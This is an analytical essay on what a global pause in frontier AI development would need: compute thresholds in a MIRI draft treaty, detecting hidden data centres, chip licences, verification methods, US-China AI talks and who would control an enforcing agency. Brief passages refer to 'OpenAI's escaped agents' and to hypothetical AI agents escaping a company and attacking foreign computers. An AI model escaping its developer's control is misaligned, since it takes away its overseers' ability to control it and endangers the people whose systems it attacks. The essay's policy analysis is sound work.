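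Within the United States, then, a few officials could overrule the company that built the models, at least over who could use them. They also gained influence that lasted beyond the 18 days. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to some new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to, with no order needed.

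The officials still depended on the companies. Amazon's researchers supplied the evidence, and Anthropic built a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The order covered access to two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic from training a better one, although losing its foreign employees' help would have made that harder.

The order also could not restrain anyone in China. On 16 June, four days after it took effect, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. A customer who had lost access to Fable 5 could therefore download a replacement that was four to six months behind the frontier and that American officials could not switch off.

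Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open-weight models that summer and decided against it. A ban would have applied to American developers and users, but Z.ai could have kept publishing its models from China. To keep Z.ai from catching up, the United States would need much tighter control over chips or an agreement with the Chinese government.

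## What a global pause would need

When the US government's order took Fable 5 off the market, Z.ai kept publishing its models in China. A government that fears AI can stop its own companies, but it needs other governments to stop theirs. For a global pause, the countries able to build the most capable AI would have to agree to it, be able to check on one another, and have a way to stop anyone who refuses to join or breaks the rules.

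In June 2026, Anthropic set out two requirements for a credible slowdown, according to Quartz (2026). Several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic did not propose stopping alone, because it thought this would only change who was in the lead. Its requirements do not specify what should happen to a developer that refuses.

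### Few parties now, many later

A pause would need very few governments at first. The most capable models come from the United States, and the closest followers come from China. It would help to include the countries that supply the hardware, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and two of them are South Korean. The five governments form only 10 pairs and could negotiate by telephone, so difficulty communicating is not what prevents them from agreeing.

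A global pause would need more governments to take part as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A run of 10^27 operations would therefore take about 700 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost $1.4 billion, which few companies can afford.

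Better training methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds each year, then in a little over six years an equally capable model would take 10^24 operations and cost about $1.4 million. Universities and medium-sized companies in most countries could pay that. A pause would then need the consent of nearly every government, so easy communication would matter much more than it does among five governments, but anyone breaking the pause would also be much harder to find.

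### The treaty drafted at MIRI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a complete draft treaty for a pause. One of them, Aaron Scher, presented an early version in August 2025 in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* That version has 16 articles and would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in dozens of countries.

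The later version of the treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten summarise would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, or using more than 10^23 to improve an existing model. The agency would monitor runs above 10^22. By common estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the treaty would forbid a run even a tenth as large.

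To enforce the limits, countries would move their AI chips into buildings that the agency can monitor. The early version covered anyone with the equivalent of eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000, and the later version raised the threshold to 16. Scher hoped that almost all the owners would be companies, and that most companies would obey the law or employ someone willing to report them. The agency would also track new chips from the factory. Scher estimated that about three factories make the central component of nearly all AI chips, but he was not sure of the number.

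Scher thought in August 2025 that people could keep using existing models during a pause because, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous one. He added that the rules would have to be different if somebody had. By December 2026 AI models were doing a growing share of AI research and could find and exploit serious software flaws. An agreement that stopped new training runs but let companies run thousands of copies of their best model on AI research would leave a large gap. A pause that began now would probably also have to restrict what existing models may do.

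The treaty would also ban research into more capable AI, since better methods get more out of the same chips. If a ban slowed progress so that the number of operations needed fell by a third each year instead of two-thirds, the drop from 10^27 to 10^24 would take 17 years instead of six. Scher pointed out that governments already forbid some research, such as developing biological weapons. American law even treats certain nuclear ideas as secret from the moment somebody has them, though he acknowledged that this rule is extreme and controversial.

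He considered the research ban one of the plan's weak points because it is hard to verify. A person can improve an algorithm with a notebook and a few chips, and satellite images wouldn't show it. Automation might make the ban easier to verify in one respect, because AI systems need many chips to do research. If they replace human researchers, more of the research will happen in buildings that inspectors can enter.

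### How small a data centre can hide

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, including MIRI's. They divided the work into three problems:

- **Preventing escape.** Chips in a monitored building must not do anything the agreement forbids.
- **Controlling new supply.** Every new chip must go to a monitored building.
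- **Finding hidden capacity.** Inspectors must locate chips that somebody already owns and has not declared.

The eight proposals help most with preventing escape. Koopmanschap and Barten think current technology can solve both this problem and that of controlling the supply of new chips, if governments cooperate. Inspectors who could not tell what a data centre was doing could cut its power. If inspectors could not track new chips, governments could halt production, because so few factories make them. Both solutions are crude and expensive.

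Finding hidden capacity gets harder as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size of training run, or an equivalent measure such as facility size, below which an enforcement method stops working. They put it at roughly 10,000 H100s for hidden data centres.

A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off the same amount of heat. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the site needs cooling towers or big water-cooled machines. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so one that does stands out in a satellite picture. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of them fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

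The 10,000-chip figure rests on thin evidence from a single open-source project, which used software to sort satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Four sites are too few to establish a firm boundary. Intelligence agencies may do better, but none of these tests involved an owner who was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they thought the largest would be difficult to conceal.

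Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and found the buildings that house 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips, or 5% of the total, with no known owner. That would be enough for ten secret sites with 100,000 chips each.

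Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit it has to break. Four of the eight proposals name one. MIRI's is 10^24 operations, the Compute Pause Button's is 10^25, and the other two allow up to 10^27. With the same assumptions about the H100 as before, these runs would take:

| Size of site | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
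| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Annual inspections would be much too slow to deter this, as the earlier calculation of the detection lag showed. But the resulting model would be much smaller than GPT-4. To complete a run of 10^27 operations in less than a year, a cheater would need a site of about 100,000 chips, which inspectors would have a good chance of finding. A strict limit is therefore easy to break by a small amount, but a breach would have to be far larger to cause a disaster.

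The margin shrinks as methods improve. If the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year, after four years the hidden site with 1,000 chips could do in one year what would have taken it 79 years. A pause of a year or two could probably rely on finding large data centres, but a decade-long pause would need either an effective research ban or a way to find sites the size of a supermarket.

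Cheaper information technology clearly helps with monitoring a pause. A small project with free software and satellite images can now do work that once required an intelligence agency. Inspecting known sites is also unlikely to be too expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt. If each visit cost $100,000, visiting all of them once a year would cost at most $3 billion, less than a tenth of the price of a single one-gigawatt data centre. Even with lower costs, however, a hidden data centre can look like a supermarket, and a government can refuse to let inspectors in.

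The analysis covers only technical feasibility. It does not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation. It also leaves out ordinary gaming chips. If developers learn to train a large model on many small sites joined by slow connections, inspectors will learn less from the size of any one building.

### A pause button, and the parts it still lacks

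Another proposal would build some of the enforcement into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping large training runs by restricting the computing power available for them. It combines changes to the chips, a register of where they go, and laws on who may make or buy them. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the system needs all three, like the legs of a tripod.

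They use taxes to explain why the system should prevent violations as well as detect them. Many employers deduct tax before they pay their workers, which works better than asking for the money a year later. Similarly, a chip could need a licence that expires after a set period. If the owner broke the rules, the agency would not renew the licence, and the chip would stop working without inspectors having to switch it off.

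The limit on computing power for training would have to fall as methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise it, using a range of tests. If somebody reached a known level of performance with half the usual computing power, the panel could lower the limit to match. These revisions would make the agreement more durable, but each reduction would restrict the parties further, so they would have to renegotiate or let the panel decide.

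Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their methods are not ready, especially those that require new hardware. Scher gave a similar account of verification. An agency that started work today would have some of its tools and lack others:

| Method | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| Finding large data centres by satellite | Works above about 10,000 H100s if nobody hides them |
| Placing inspectors and cameras in declared data centres | Possible now, with the owner's and government's consent |
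| Following new chips from the factory | Possible now, because there are few factories |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | Early research |
| Slowing the connections between groups of chips | Early research |
| Licences and limits built into chips | Current chips are not secure enough |
| Finding data centres with 1,000 H100s or fewer | No reliable method |
| Checking that nobody is doing banned research | No reliable method |

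An inspector can check a training run by repeating part of it, much as an auditor spot-checks a company's accounts. The owner records every step, and the inspector repeats a random selection and compares the results. If the owner had forged 1% of the steps, checking 300 randomly chosen steps would expose the forgery about 95% of the time. This would use only a tiny fraction of the original computing power. But the method can check only work that the owner has declared.

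Groups of chips have to exchange corrections constantly during a large training run, but very little when they answer users' questions. Slowing the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips would therefore make large runs very inefficient, while the data centre could keep serving customers. Scher warned that this would stop working if developers got better at training across slow connections.

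Limits built into the chips are harder to protect, because a chip's owner may be a government with years to take it apart. Scher thinks current chips could not withstand that. Secure chips would lower the cost of monitoring more than anything else in the table, because they could report their activity or block forbidden work. Even after engineers design them, the millions of older chips will take years to wear out.

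### Penalties for those who refuse

A country may reject the treaty, or sign it and then cheat. MIRI's draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a member that suspects another of hiding a data centre could ask for inspectors to visit. Members would also share what their intelligence agencies find, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers. If a country continued the banned work, whether or not it had joined, members could start with measures such as trade restrictions and, as a last resort, disable or destroy its hardware.

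A country that imports its chips is the easiest to stop. Suppliers can refuse to sell it more, and its existing chips will gradually become outdated. China is harder to stop because it makes some of its own chips. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. So if the United States or China broke the pause, the realistic penalty would be that the other resumed development too, and that threat is least believable when both think the technology is most dangerous.

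Lower coordination costs help less with enforcement than with the other two requirements. Governments can agree on sanctions faster if their officials can talk at any hour, but each government that imposes them loses trade and would rather let others do it, so free-riding is a problem here too. It is less of a problem when one country controls something the offender badly needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines.

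### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again in September 2026, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that this was the first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he and Donald Trump agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

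A channel of this kind could be useful even without an agreement to slow down. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, China might mistake it for an attack by the United States. A quick call could prevent retaliation. Both sides want to avoid that mistake, so this is a coordination problem that communication mostly solves.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue will discuss in November"), expressed hope that the next round would settle these points, and called for a shared definition of a major risk, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for failing to report. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China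 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the plans contained no commitment to slow AI development.

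The presidents met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month or exchanged any testing methods. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), was still proposing that future talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

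The two leaders also wanted different things. At their meeting, Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. He had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

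Xi's words don't prove that China would accept a pause. A country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader, and nobody has asked China to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but so far they have not agreed to any slowdown. This shows that a lack of communication is not the main obstacle.

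### Starting with something smaller

Amodei made coordination with China and other authoritarian states the last of his three steps, and stressed how difficult it would be to verify. He ranked the possible agreements from a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI up to a full pause. Without an agreement, he argued, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, since authoritarian states would otherwise overtake them. An agreement with China would remove that limit for as long as both sides complied, so verification would be very valuable to a country that wants more time.

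Less demanding agreements are easier to accept but not always easier to check. No satellite can show whether an officer really considered an AI system's advice before approving a strike, so the promise made in Shenzhen is almost impossible to verify. A switched-off data centre is much easier to recognise. Governments may therefore be willing to sign only agreements they can't monitor. Small agreements could still build working relationships, and the officials who run an incident channel might later run inspections.

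Chatham House, a research institute in London, suggested in March 2026 that a serious agreement may need a crisis first. Nuclear history offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over missiles in Cuba in October 1962. The crisis led them to cooperate, and within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the treaty covered only tests that each side could check from outside. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

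Waiting for a crisis to bring about an agreement is a poor plan for AI. An accident might be too large to recover from, or too small to change anyone's mind, as OpenAI's escaped agents seem to have been for the two governments. It could also make the governments blame each other. A crisis is more likely to lead to a good agreement if somebody has already written the text and tested the inspections.

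Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that an agreement on AI need not rest on trust. In her old field, governments that don't trust one another assess each other's controls on money laundering. Foreign banks may become wary of customers from a country that does badly, so governments have a reason to comply whatever they think of the assessors. This approach can replace trust with inspection and penalties, but only where inspectors can find what they are looking for, and they could miss a hidden site with 1,000 chips.

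Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people give up on coordination too quickly. In a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace listed valuable technologies that societies have restricted or delayed, including nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined genes from different species. Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race, since a country gains nothing by being the first to build something that destroys it.

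These examples are good evidence that people sometimes give up a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence that rivals would keep to an AI pause designed to prevent secret development, because most of the restrictions came from national regulators or from scientists who already knew each other. A country that delayed nuclear power did not expect its neighbour to gain a permanent military advantage from building reactors. Grace's point about the arms race matters more, because two governments that both accepted it would face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Their beliefs about the danger may therefore affect a pause more than how easily they can communicate.

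### Who would control the pause

An agency able to enforce a pause would decide who may build advanced AI. This is control over entry, the highest grade of control. Its inspectors would know where the world's chips are. If it issued the licences that kept the chips running, it could shut down a country's AI by withholding them. A few officials, or the few governments that appointed them, would have the kind of power that people fear a chief executive could have.

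Those enforcing a global pause could misuse their power in several ways. Powerful members might exempt their own military projects. A government could seize the monitored data centres on its territory, and gathering the chips in a few places would make that easier. The pause could also continue after it was no longer needed, since agencies rarely recommend their own closure. Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton applies here, because a worldwide agency would leave no country outside its authority to try a different policy.

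A global pause modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could let a few states keep AI capabilities that the others give up. As Scher described the treaty, the countries that had nuclear weapons kept them, and the others gave them up in return for access to nuclear power. The nuclear states also promised to work towards disarmament, but more than half a century later they still have their weapons.

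Some of the proposed safeguards concern who belongs to the agency. The Toda Peace Institute argues that the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems should go to a body with wider legitimacy than a coalition of democracies acting alone. In this body, the United Nations would work with regional organisations and independent assessors, and the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks would have a central part in setting the standards. Wider membership would make the agency harder for one government to capture, but it would also make decisions harder to reach, and requiring 193 governments to approve an inspection would be far too slow, even if it were fair.

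Other safeguards limit what the agency can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat making the rules, enforcing them and checking compliance as separate functions, and different bodies could carry them out. Revoking a chip licence could require electronic signatures from several rival governments, so that none of them could switch off another's computers alone. Cryptographic methods might one day let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model. The agency would then have less to steal, and governments would have less reason to keep it out. These methods need secure hardware that the pause itself also needs and does not yet have.

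Supporters of a pause can also argue that it spreads power, because it stops the leaders along with everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI could not shut out competitors and keep building, as a cartel would, and neither could use a lead of a few months to get permanently ahead. A pause that began before AI could replace most researchers and soldiers would also preserve those people's ability to refuse orders.

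How much power a pause would spread depends on where the limit is set. A limit at the level of today's best model would let the followers catch up. MIRI's limit is far lower, and would leave Anthropic with a model that nobody else was allowed to match, unless the agreement also restricted the use of existing models. Open-weight models would reduce Anthropic's lead, since anyone can already download one that is only about three months behind. The owners of the most chips could still run far more copies than anyone else, and would still have that advantage when the pause ended.
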